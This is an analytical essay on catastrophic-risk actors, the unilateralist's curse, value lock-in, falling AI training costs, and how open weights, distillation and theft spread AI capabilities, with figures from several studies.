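A Type-2a vulnerability needs only a few actors, because each of them has a strong incentive to do the damage. Bostrom's example is a Cold War in which submarines are easy to track and missiles easy to destroy, so only the superpower that strikes first survives. Both might then attack out of fear. In Sotos's terms, E is only two but P is very high. An actor can face such an incentive without wanting to harm anyone. Bostrom suggests that if the Manhattan Project's scientists had found a 1% chance that the first nuclear test would ignite the atmosphere, they might still have gone ahead for fear that Germany would test a bomb first.

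It is not clear that individuals are becoming more dangerous. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a response to Bostrom's paper, Hanson (2018) says he has yet to see a data series showing that small groups can do more damage than they used to. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who said in 2012 that a person working alone cannot kill more people than someone could 2,000 years ago. He also quotes Anders Sandberg, who found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do. Sandberg looked at an index of the theoretical lethality of weapons, which rises extremely fast up to the hydrogen bomb. But the AK-47 and nuclear weapons are about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons need large support teams.

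This is good evidence against a steady trend, but much weaker evidence about sudden discoveries. A similar series drawn up in 1938 would have given no hint of the atomic bomb. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, recalls that Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and knew explosives well, was sure that the bomb would never go off. Nielsen also imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and magnesium sand. Its inhabitants would have no experience of fire and would find the idea implausible until they understood a lot of chemistry, after which any of them could set the whole landscape alight. He contrasts Bostrom's hypothesis with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that humanity is extremely unlikely to find anything like this, and leaves open which is true.

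### Acting too often for the common good

A version of this problem would exist even if no one were malicious. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes actors who all want what is best for everyone. Each can take some step alone, such as releasing particles into the atmosphere to cool the planet, and does so if the step seems to do more good than harm. Their estimates contain random errors, so a harmful step will be taken if even one actor's estimate is optimistic enough.

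If each of N actors independently has a probability p of wrongly judging the step to be beneficial, the probability that at least one takes it is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Suppose the true value of the step is −1, and each actor's estimate of it has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. A single actor then gets it wrong about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one actor takes the step is about 50% with four actors, 79% with nine, and 97% with twenty. The risk rises even though each actor's judgement is no worse, because the most optimistic actor decides for all of them.

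Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, who released European rabbits in Australia in 1859 because he thought a few could do little harm. Many other people could have released rabbits but had not. A less clear case is the American magazine *The Progressive*, which worked out and published the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb in the late 1970s. Perhaps four governments knew the secret, and all had kept it. The magazine's staff thought that secrecy let a small elite control nuclear policy and that ending it was worth the risk of helping other countries build the bomb.

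Something similar could easily happen in a deliberation period. After two centuries, a government might sincerely conclude that humanity had deliberated long enough and that waiting longer would be a terrible waste. If ten governments could each act on that conclusion, the least patient one would decide when the deliberation ended.

An actor who understands the problem can correct for it by asking what the step is probably worth given that everyone else has declined to take it. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how cautious actors should be when good and bad steps are equally likely beforehand and the errors in their estimates are as large as the typical differences in value. If only one actor can take the step, it should do so on any estimate above zero. If two can, each should wait for an estimate above 0.54, and if four can, for an estimate above 1. Actors could also hold a vote or follow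 an existing institution. American microbiologists did something like this in 1974, when they agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA until a conference could settle the safety rules, a pause that lasted less than a year.

If only capable actors vote on whether to take the step, the voters will lean towards taking it, because some other actors will have decided long before that it was unwise and never developed the ability to take it.

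The curse also works in reverse when any one actor can block a step. If ending the deliberation required everyone's consent, the most cautious participant would decide when it ended, and it would tend to run too long. This gives some support to Hanson's worry that a small group with a veto could keep a long reflection going forever. In the model, a majority vote guards well against both errors if everyone obeys the result.

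Bostrom and colleagues concede that people who defied their peers have often done good, and mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. This is a reasonable argument for tolerating dissenters when others can limit or repair the harm they do, but it is much weaker when a dissenter could lock in values, because nobody could correct a mistake.

### Wanting to rule and wanting to destroy

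Very few people want to destroy the world. Torres (2016), in *Who would destroy the world?*, notes that most terrorists and states have aims that require humanity to survive. The Irish Republican Army, for example, needed people to survive in Northern Ireland to achieve its aims there. The exceptions Torres lists include people who believe an apocalypse will bring redemption, people who think human extinction would save the biosphere, and people who want to kill as many others as they can before they die. They also include negative utilitarians, who think morality consists in minimizing suffering and might conclude that it would be best if nobody existed.

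A few such groups have existed. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Determining the True Extent of Terrorism’s Existential Threat* names Aum Shinrikyo and RISE, a 1970s Chicago group that wanted to destroy humanity. Even people like these have different aims. *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* distinguishes between killing a large part of the population, destroying civilization, setting off a global war and causing extinction. Many dangerous people want only one of these.

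Wanting one's own values to win is far more common. In his Forethought essay on lasting influence, MacAskill argues that rulers have tried to entrench their power or their ideology throughout history. A crusade that began in 1209 killed about 200,000 Cathars, members of a Christian sect in southern France, and by 1350 the sect had disappeared from Europe. In sixteenth-century England, Mary I burned Protestants and ordered everyone to attend Mass, and a few years later Elizabeth I banned Mass and executed Catholics. Stalin's purges killed around a million people between 1936 and 1938. MacAskill adds that leaders in several countries, including Russia, China and Hungary, have recently extended their hold on power.

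None of these rulers could have fixed the whole world's values for millions of years, and most probably never considered it. MacAskill replies that someone who has secured power for ten years has the same reasons to secure it for another ten. Power makes almost any goal easier to pursue. Declining to lock in one's values can even seem reckless, since democrats and fascists may each fear that the other will take over later. If each side expects the other to lock in its values at the first opportunity, the situation resembles a Type-2a vulnerability, and people with ordinary motives might act first.

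*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay cross-posted to the EA Forum, estimates very roughly that 500 million to a billion people, or 6–12% of the world's population, are fanatics. It defines fanatics by their absolute certainty, their hatred of an enemy group and their willingness to use any means, and argues that they would resist further reflection and try to lock in their existing values.

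The estimate rests mostly on surveys about support for ideological violence, and people can express such support without being willing to act on it. The half a billion people it counts would surely not all seize the world if they had the chance. But if only one in a thousand would, that is 500,000 people, about sixty times as many as an apocalyptic residual of one in a million. Both fractions are guesses, but either could be wrong by a factor of ten and the wish to impose values would still be more common than the wish to destroy. Many people who are not fanatics might also be tempted to seize the world.

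More people would want to rule than to destroy civilization, which few would want. But the desire to rule isn't necessarily the greater danger, because at most one actor at a time can be strong enough to rule the world, while many more might one day be able to destroy civilization. The danger would be greatest if an irreversible step were both easy and attractive to people with ordinary ambitions. Claiming distant star systems might become such a step if launching the spacecraft ever became easy.

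P is probably higher for the people closest to having such power than for the average person, because those who lead governments or armed movements have usually spent years trying to become leaders.

### Where the simple model goes wrong

Sotos's formula assumes that actors decide independently, but the nuclear powers do not. If the United States and Russia would each launch only in a war with the other, their two risks are largely the same risk, and adding them overstates the danger. But each new power also adds rivalries. Two armed states make one pair and nine make 36, so if most of the danger comes from wars between pairs, the risk grows much faster than the number of states. Attackers may also inspire imitators, as Bostrom expects would happen after someone destroyed a first city.

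Uncertainty about P has a large effect on the estimated chance of survival. Suppose P is the same for all 179,765 researchers, and is equally likely to be one in a million or one in a billion. Civilization would almost certainly fail within a century in the first case and almost certainly survive in the second, so its chance of surviving is about 49%. Putting the average of the two values into the formula gives only about one in 8,000, which is wrong because all the researchers share whichever value is true. Prospects may therefore be much better than an average estimate of P suggests, but only because people may be far more restrained than feared.

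P could also fall over time. With a constant total risk of one in a thousand per year, a deliberation period has only a 5% chance of lasting 3,000 years. If the risk starts at the same level but falls by 1% every year, the period has about a 90% chance of never ending this way. Better defences or a more peaceful culture might cause such a decline. Sustaining it would be harder, since one very dangerous decade could add more risk than all the later centuries combined.

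Deterrence lowers P for actors who have something to lose. Many strategists think the Cold War became more stable in the mid-1960s, once both superpowers had enough weapons that would survive a first strike. Threats don't deter the apocalyptic residual, even if every attacker is certain to be caught. They only partly deter would-be rulers, who have reason to fear failing but know that nobody could punish them if they succeeded.

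Deterrence also does not prevent accidents. Torres imagines 500 people who each have a 1% chance per decade of accidentally pressing a button that destroys the world. The probability that none of them presses it in a decade is 0.99^500, or less than 1%. The 1% figure is invented, but laboratories and early-warning systems do have accidents, and screening out malicious people would not prevent them.

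The most willing actors may be less competent than average, so multiplying the number of skilled people by the average person's willingness could exaggerate the risk. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* gives several examples of dogma making regimes less effective. Nazi Germany's nuclear programme suffered because the regime rejected relativity and quantum mechanics as "Jewish physics", and Islamic State wasted resources defending the unimportant town of Dabiq because of a prophecy. But fanatical regimes have sometimes let their engineers work without ideological interference, as Germany did with the V-2 rocket and the Soviet Union with the atomic bomb. And someone who ends a deliberation period out of ordinary ambition or sincere impatience may be perfectly competent.

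These corrections all change how fast the risk rises with the number of capable actors, but only rivalry over conquest can make the risk fall as that number grows. A state with no serious rival might be able to take over the world, and a second state of similar strength could stop it. The second state would raise the risk of a catastrophic war but lower the risk of conquest, so the safest number of great powers is not necessarily the smallest.

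### Lock-in without a defector

Hanson objects that many small, correlated choices can add up to irreversible change. A deliberation period could end this way without any capable actor. Bostrom's category for this is the Type-2b vulnerability, in which a great many people have an incentive to do something slightly harmful and the combined effect devastates civilization. A much more severe form of global warming would be an example.

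To show how little temptation might lead to catastrophe, Bostrom imagines an action that saves each person who takes it a fraction of a year's income, but devastates civilization if half the world's people take it. He guesses that a saving of less than 1% could tempt half of them. If people became altruistic enough that it took 2%, this would prevent the catastrophe only if the saving fell between the two figures.

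MacAskill's Forethought essay gives an example closer to value lock-in, in which parents can choose their children's moral convictions. Many would presumably choose convictions like their own. Moral progress may depend on new generations not simply inheriting the views of the old, so it could stop without any dictator ordering it. Adults might also fix their own convictions, for instance by making their loyalty to a party or a religion unshakable, and their neighbours might expect them to.

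These cases show that Hanson's objection is more than a complaint about excessive caution. But a lot of irreversible change would not harm a deliberation period, because it leaves people's values as varied as before. For example, the worldwide spread of English would be almost impossible to undo now, but English speakers still hold widely different moral views.

Gradual change also gives people time to notice it and respond, and the response doesn't have to be perfect. If a practice becomes dangerous only when half the world takes it up, a tax or a law that most people obey is enough. But a ban on a weapon that one person could use to end civilization works only if everyone obeys it.

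Hanson could fairly answer that countries compete, so those that restrain themselves might fall behind those that do not. Bostrom accepts much of this. He writes that even a state that could perfectly enforce its own laws would not solve a Type-2b problem unless enough other states agreed to adopt the same rules.

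## How fast a given AI capability gets cheaper

The number of actors that could lock in values depends partly on how many can afford a powerful AI model. Researchers agree that training a model to any given standard gets cheaper every year, but their estimates of how fast range from less than twofold a year to about sixtyfold. Within a few years, that range could be the difference between dozens of actors and many thousands.

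### From dollars to performance

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe two steps that turn money into model performance. A developer first spends i dollars to get b = h(i) operations, where h depends on the price and speed of chips. The developer then uses these operations to train a model with performance p = a(b), where a depends on the quality of the training methods. Together these give p = a(h(i)), which Pilz and colleagues call compute efficiency. Performance here is directly measurable, such as how well a model predicts the next word. Capabilities, such as fixing a program, result from performance but can appear quite suddenly as it rises.

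Both conversions improve over time. Next year's chips will do more operations for the same money, and next year's methods will get more performance from the same operations. If $10 million is just enough to reach some level of performance today, it will be more than enough next year, and somebody with less money will be able to reach that level. This is the access effect. (The same improvements also let the largest spenders go further than before, which is the performance effect.)

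Pilz and colleagues illustrate the access effect with three actors with fixed budgets: a leading developer, a company with a moderate budget, and an individual. As efficiency improves, the leading developer can afford a new capability first, then the company, and eventually the individual. Some older capabilities have already become much cheaper. Training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of almost fourfold a year. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic said it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of the price.

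The simplest version of the model assumes that training data is sufficient and that every actor benefits equally from each improvement. The second assumption has become less realistic. OpenAI published the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but almost nothing of the kind for GPT-4 in 2023. A secret improvement lowers costs only for the company that has it, until someone leaks it, takes it to a new employer or discovers it independently. Costs for outsiders therefore probably fall later and less evenly than the model implies.

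### Chips, algorithms and data

Chips' contribution is the easiest to measure. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI trends, finds that AI chips' performance per dollar has grown by about 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016, after adjusting for inflation, but is roughly 200 times as powerful. At 49% a year, the cost of a fixed number of operations falls to a tenth in nearly six years.

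Researchers usually call the rest "algorithmic progress", meaning that a developer needs fewer operations to get the same result. Beren Millidge, in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, argues that the name is misleading because much of the improvement comes from better training data. Developers used to train on almost any text they could download. Now they filter it heavily, pay experts to write more, and use other AI models to generate a great deal of it.

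In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared the effects of newer data and newer training recipes by training small models with every combination of published recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. Switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, while switching recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Both changes together improved compute efficiency by a factor of 1.57 per year. Their largest runs used 10^19 operations, about a millionth of what GPT-4 took, and they did not test expert-written or AI-generated text.

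A second comparison measures the combined effect of all the causes, with a rough estimate for each. Andrej Karpathy's nanochat, a small open-source language model, matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks and costs $73 to train. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, so the cost fell by a factor of about 600 in seven years, or 2.5 each year. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes suggests how this fall breaks down: a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from running the hardware more efficiently and 8 from better data. The total is solid, but Byrnes offers the split only as a plausible guess.

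### Three times a year or sixty

The most widely cited rate comes from a 2024 Epoch AI study of language models from 2012 to 2023. Anson Ho and colleagues fitted a statistical model relating each model's performance to its size, amount of training data and date. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given performance fell about threefold a year, halving roughly every eight months. The study covered only pretraining, not post-training. In a February 2026 article for Epoch AI, Ho updated the estimate to a range of 1.5 to 64 times less compute each year. He also concedes that the 2024 method wrongly assumed all laboratories had equally good software at any given time, which could have made the original estimate much too high or too low.

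In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) used a longer record of capabilities. Any single test soon becomes too easy for the best models, so they combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests to put all the models on one scale. They assumed that a model's capability is C = k log F + b, where F is its training compute, k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of its algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed C falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k).

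They estimated that b rose by 0.297 a year and that k was 0.168, which gives a factor of about 6 a year. But a small error in k changes the result a lot, and they had to estimate k from only three generations of Meta's Llama models. The first two generations on their own imply a factor of four or five a year, and the third implies about twenty. The full range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold.

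Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) used a simpler method in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (December 2025). For each of several capability levels, Scher used data from 2023 to 2025 to find the first model to reach it and each later model that reached it with less compute than any before, then fitted a trend line to the compute these models used. The compute needed fell by a factor of 16 a year on the median line, and by a factor of about 60 on an average that gave more weight to the better-documented levels. Scher's overall guess, taking other studies into account, was a factor of 20 a year, with an 80% chance that the figure is between 2 and 200.

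In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) measured the cost of using models rather than training them. They calculated what each model cost to run on several standard tests between April 2024 and late 2025, including the extra text that newer models generate while reasoning. The price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of five to ten each year, partly because chips got cheaper and partly because companies cut their profit margins. To exclude the effect of margins, they looked only at open-weight models, which any company can offer. After they also adjusted for falling hardware prices, the decline was about threefold a year.

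Official and policy documents reflect this disagreement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor of two to six a year. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), an analysis of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, gives a range of three to sixty. Ho's best guess is now about ten times a year for all training, including post-training, with an 80% chance that the figure is between two and fifty. He adds that this guess might change from day to day.

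### What the rates measure

Scher's figure is higher partly because it measures catch-up progress, which is the fall in compute needed to repeat something another developer has already done. Progress at the frontier, by contrast, is how much further the leading developers can get with the compute they have. Catching up is easier because the follower knows the goal is possible and may know roughly how the leader reached it.

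A follower can also learn from the leader's model through distillation, which trains a small model to imitate the answers of a larger "teacher" model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities and took about 3% as much compute to train, not counting the compute used to train the teacher. Ho and colleagues excluded models they knew to be distilled, while Scher kept them because future developers will also have existing models to learn from. Scher's choice seems better for counting capable actors, provided that followers can get the teacher's answers, which they can't do if the leader keeps a dangerous model entirely to itself.

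The 2024 study's data also ends before most of the growth in reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Ho cites an estimate that early reasoning models improved as much on some tests as they would have with ten times the pretraining compute. But they cost more to run, so some of the apparent saving on training is a cost moved to running the model.

Some of the difference is noise. At one of Scher's capability levels, the trend line for compute fell by a factor of about 30,000 a year, while at the next level it fell by a factor of only two. Because the method picks the model that used the least compute at each level, it also picks out models whose compute has been underestimated. Newer models may also have been trained more on the kinds of questions in the tests, which would make them look more capable than they are.

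The choice of first model can distort the result too. DeepSeek-V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours to train and matched or beat Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which came out only five months earlier and took about 31 million hours on better chips. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley et al., 2025) puts the gain at roughly elevenfold. At that rate, the compute needed would fall about 300-fold in a year, which is implausibly fast for AI research. Meta had probably just used far more compute than it needed.

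Rohin Shah, a co-author of the Rosetta Stone paper, raised this objection to Scher's analysis, naming Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3. When Scher removed both models, the weighted average fell from about 60-fold a year to 44-fold, while the median stayed at 16-fold. Shah accepted that these models were not the main cause but still thought the method unreliable. Their forecasts for the following year were nevertheless fairly close, with Scher's implying a twentyfold fall and Shah's about a thirteenfold one.

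Byrnes argues that the lower figures agree by coincidence, since they measure different things. These figures are Epoch AI's threefold rate, the threefold rate from *The Price of Progress* and a guess of fourfold by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. The figure from *The Price of Progress* is about running models, and Byrnes thinks distillation explains most of it. Amodei's guess probably counts some gains twice. For example, a company that uses its chips at 60% of their full speed might buy many more and find that the larger system reaches only 40%. If its engineers get the figure back to 60%, they may describe this as a 1.5-fold software improvement, even though estimates based on the company's growing stock of chips already include that capacity.

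Byrnes estimates that the core learning algorithm has improved by less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. His estimate excludes the adoption of the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, and one later correction to how developers sized their models. He says he is far from an expert on training language models. An actor with a fixed budget benefits from past savings whether they came from algorithms, data or efficient use of chips, but the source affects how long costs can keep falling, because chips can't run faster than their full speed and developers can't keep getting better text indefinitely by filtering the same web pages.

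### Improvements that favour large budgets

Some new methods save a larger share of compute when a developer uses more of it. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) express the saving as a function f(C), where a new method needs C/f(C) operations to match what the old one does with C. If f is constant, the method is scale-independent and cuts everyone's compute by the same factor. A method is scale-dependent if f rises with C, which gives the largest reductions to developers who use the most compute.

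They trained small transformers and compared them with LSTMs, the leading type of language model before the transformer. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach an easy performance target, and about a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one. Extending these trends to the large models of 2023, they estimate that switching to transformers reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352. A correction in 2022, when developers learned that they had been making models too large for the amount of text they trained on, gave a further factor of 3.7. All the other improvements they analyzed gave a combined factor of only 2.6. Multiplied together, these come to about 3,360. The switch to transformers and the 2022 correction, whose effects both depend on scale, account for 88% of that total in logarithmic terms. For a developer using only 10^16 operations, the total might be about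 20, which is less than the gain from better chips over the same period.

On this account, a company that adopted transformers in 2018 and then only bought more chips would seem to make algorithmic progress every year, because its models' advantage over LSTMs would keep growing. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues find that, for one series of increasingly large modern models, the measured gain grows by about 63% a year when the comparison is with LSTMs but does not grow when it is with an ordinary transformer.

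This matters for the access effect because the first developer to reach a dangerous capability will presumably already be using a transformer or something better, so followers cannot save anything by adopting the same architecture. The threefold rate from 2012 to 2023 may therefore overstate how quickly such a capability would become cheaper. The switch to transformers cannot explain Scher's result, though, since nearly all the models in that comparison were transformers. Better data, distillation and reasoning are more likely explanations.

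Scale-dependence is also a reason to expect costs to fall more slowly as they get lower. For example, a new method might cut the cost of a billion-dollar project tenfold, to $100 million, but only halve the cost of a million-dollar one, to $500,000. Running costs have followed a similar pattern, although the causes may differ. In *The Price of Progress*, the price of reaching the highest range of scores on a difficult science test fell by a factor of 31 a year, while the price of reaching the lowest range fell by a factor of only 1.7.

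The size of this effect is uncertain because the largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the estimates for 2023 extend the trend to training runs more than ten thousand times as large. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* suggests that the true effect could be stronger. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues assumed a constant twofold saving from mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the model processes each word, but other studies put the saving at 7 or 20 times and found that it grew with compute. By contrast, Patel and Han expect careful data filtering to help small models most, since large models have room to learn from poor text as well as good. Compared with large developers, small ones may therefore gain less from new designs but more from better data.

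### From cost to a number of actors

Suppose that training a model with some dangerous capability costs $1 billion today. If the compute it needs falls threefold a year, the cost is about $37 million after three years. If it falls sixteenfold a year, the cost is about $4 million after two years. These figures assume constant chip prices. If chips also keep improving by 49% a year, the costs fall to about $11 million and $1.8 million.

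How many actors this adds depends on how many have budgets of each size. No public data settle that, so these numbers are only illustrative. Suppose ten actors can spend $1 billion on one training run, and the number that can spend at least x dollars is 10 × (1 billion/x)^α, where a higher α means the number grows faster as the price falls. If α is 1, a tenfold price cut brings in ten times as many actors, so 100 could afford $100 million and 1,000 could afford $10 million. If α is 0.5, a tenfold cut brings in about three times as many, and if it is 1.5, about 32 times as many. The table shows the number of actors that could afford the model after three years, with chip prices held constant.

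| Yearly fall in compute needed | Cost after three years | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | $37 million | 52 | 270 | 1,400 |
| 6 times | $4.6 million | 150 | 2,200 | 32,000 |
| 10 times | $1 million | 320 | 10,000 | 320,000 |
| 16 times | $240,000 | 640 | 41,000 | 2.6 million |

The highest count is about fifty thousand times the lowest. The distribution of budgets matters as much as the rate of progress. If costs fall sixteenfold a year and α is 0.5, the count is the same as if costs fall fourfold a year and α is 1. So even a perfect measurement of algorithmic progress would leave the number of actors very uncertain.

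The largest counts are implausibly high as estimates of capable actors. Millions of people and organizations could come up with $240,000, but most of them could not train an advanced model with it, let alone use one to end a deliberation period. Once training is that cheap, money is no longer the scarcest thing an actor needs.

The starting price also varies greatly between capabilities. Pilz and colleagues expect most dangerous capabilities to appear first in expensive general-purpose models, but they note that some specialized models are cheap from the start. Training AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10^20 operations, roughly a thousandth of what GPT-3 required in the same year. Many laboratories could already afford to train a similar tool, which might help someone design a biological weapon.

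Over a deliberation period of centuries, the rate at which costs fall matters less than whether they ever stop falling. At sixteenfold a year, the cost of a capability falls from $1 billion to $1 million in two and a half years. At threefold it takes a little over six years, and at the 1.57-fold rate that Patel and Han measured, about fifteen. A slower fall gives people more time to prepare defences, but even the slowest of these rates reaches $1 million well within a lifetime. If costs levelled off at $100 million, the number of actors able to train the model might stay small until budgets grew.

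### What the price of training leaves out

These estimates mostly cover the compute for a single successful training run. A developer also has to pay for staff, failed attempts, experiments and data. Training on thousands of chips at once is a difficult engineering problem, and few people can solve it. According to Epoch AI, people who have trained large models report that many ideas that work in small models fail in large ones, so a developer has to run some of its experiments at a larger, more expensive scale. OpenAI and Anthropic each spend billions of dollars on data, including practice environments in which models learn by trial and error.

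If these other costs fall more slowly, they limit the access effect. Suppose a project needs a $1 billion training run and $500 million for everything else. If the cost of the run falls threefold a year and the other costs don't change, then after three years the run costs $37 million and the whole project costs $537 million. The total has fallen less than threefold, even though the cost of compute has fallen 27-fold. A follower would avoid some of the other costs by using published methods and public data, and by training on the outputs of existing models. An actor that obtained the finished weights would avoid nearly all of them.

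The actor then has to run the model. Barnett estimates that a leading model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Scher cites a study in which language models wrote working attacks on software flaws for about $24 each. If a few copies of a model were enough to cause a catastrophe, almost anyone who had the weights could afford to run them.

Running costs matter much more to an actor that needs a large workforce, as one trying to take power over everyone probably would. If one copy of an AI costs $1 an hour to run, ten copies working around the clock would cost about $88,000 a year, and a million copies nearly $9 billion. If running costs fell threefold a year, the million copies would cost about $320 million a year after three years, though the actor's rivals would benefit too.

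## How open weights, copying and theft spread capabilities

An actor that cannot afford to train a powerful AI model may still get access to one. It can download published weights, train its own model on another model's answers, steal private weights, or rent a model on somebody else's servers. The number of actors with a capability can therefore jump soon after one developer has it, long before others can afford to repeat the training.

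### Getting a model without developing it

| Route | What the actor gets | Main cost | Can the developer withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published weights | A whole model, some months behind the best | Chips to run it | No |
| Distillation | An imitation, usually weaker than the original | Paying for answers, plus a training run | Only by refusing further answers |
| Theft | A whole model, perhaps an unreleased one | Breaking in or recruiting an insider, plus chips to run it | No |
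| Rented access | Use of the best released models | A fee for each request | Yes |

Renting access to a model is cheap and immediate. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), a simulated attack on a company's network used up to 100 million tokens (fragments of text usually a little shorter than a word), and that many cost about $85 with either of two leading Anthropic models. But a customer depends on the developer and the developer's government. According to The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026), the US government abruptly withdrew Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models in June 2026. A similar withdrawal could abruptly end a plan that relied on renting a model for two years.

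However, developers do not catch every misuse and cannot take back what a customer has already learned. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) cites a New York Times report that Boko Haram, the Nigerian militant group, uses AI models, most of them closed, to plan attacks.

Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, lets a follower transfer capabilities from a model it rents to one it can keep. A million answers of 10,000 tokens each would cost $250,000 at $25 per million tokens. The follower also needs a decent model to start from and the chips to train it, which usually cost far more. The leading developer can close suspicious accounts or hide its model's reasoning, but the follower keeps any answers it has already collected.

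Outsiders cannot easily tell how much distillation goes on. When the Chinese company Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 in June 2026, researchers at the software company Graphistry suggested it might be an illegal distillation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports this as an unproven claim, and Z.ai did not respond to the outlet's request for comment.

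Theft is the only one of these routes that can give an outsider a model its developer has never released. The developer still has its own copy, so it may not notice the theft. In 2023 somebody posted the weights of Meta's first Llama model online about a week after the company began sharing them with approved researchers. A company that guards its weights closely would be much harder to steal from, and the most likely thieves are probably the intelligence services of large states. A thief who keeps the weights secret adds one actor, but posting them online adds as many as open publication would. A stolen copy does not improve by itself, so a thief who cannot train models would have to steal again to keep up.

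### How far behind open models are

Researchers usually measure the lag of open-weight models by taking the best one available and finding how long ago a closed model was about as good. Epoch AI did this with its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. In October 2025 it found that open models had lagged by an average of three months since January 2023. In May 2026 it put the average since January 2026 at four months, or 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

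The four-month figure depends on a generous rule. Epoch AI recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and counted an open model as having caught up with a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. An open model that is probably a little worse can therefore count as having caught up. When Epoch AI required the open model's estimated score to be higher, the average lag was six months.

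The lag also grows every day until the next good open model appears. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a different combined index and finds that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. By this measure, the lag would have been about six months instead of three if Chinese companies had not published their weights.

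Lags in hacking ability tend to be longer. AISI gave models 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also tested it on a simulated company network, where an attacker has to complete 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as a closed model from nearly seven months earlier, although AISI gives this result less weight because it has few tests of this kind. AISI estimated an overall lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), gives fairly similar estimates of about four months in hacking and six months overall.

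In October 2026 Epoch AI compared models on a cybersecurity version of its index. Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Barry puts the lag for open-weight models at 6-7 months (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, caution that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

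A model can be close to the frontier overall but far behind in one skill. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on Raschka's index when it came out in July. But it scored 32.2% on a British and American test of hacking ability, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

Open models also lag further behind closed ones on tests whose questions are not public. One analysis posted on an internet forum in 2026 used 17 tests, eight of them private. For a series of scores on each test, usually five percentage points apart, it measured the time between the first closed model to reach the score and the first open one. The lag was eight to ten months on the private tests and four to six on the public ones.

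This is probably because developers of open models train more heavily for the public tests. CAISI's results fit this explanation. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75%, against 87% for Opus 4.8 and 90% for Mythos Preview, an early version of Anthropic's Mythos. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI wrote and keeps private, the same models scored 42%, 61% and 80%. PortBench may just be harder, which would also widen the gaps. The lag measured on private tests could also be somewhat too long, because testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to protect their questions, and a badly configured host can lower a model's scores. But there seems to be a similar gap in real work. When Epoch AI gave models tasks from its own office, open ones struggled even with the well-defined work that closed ones handled best.

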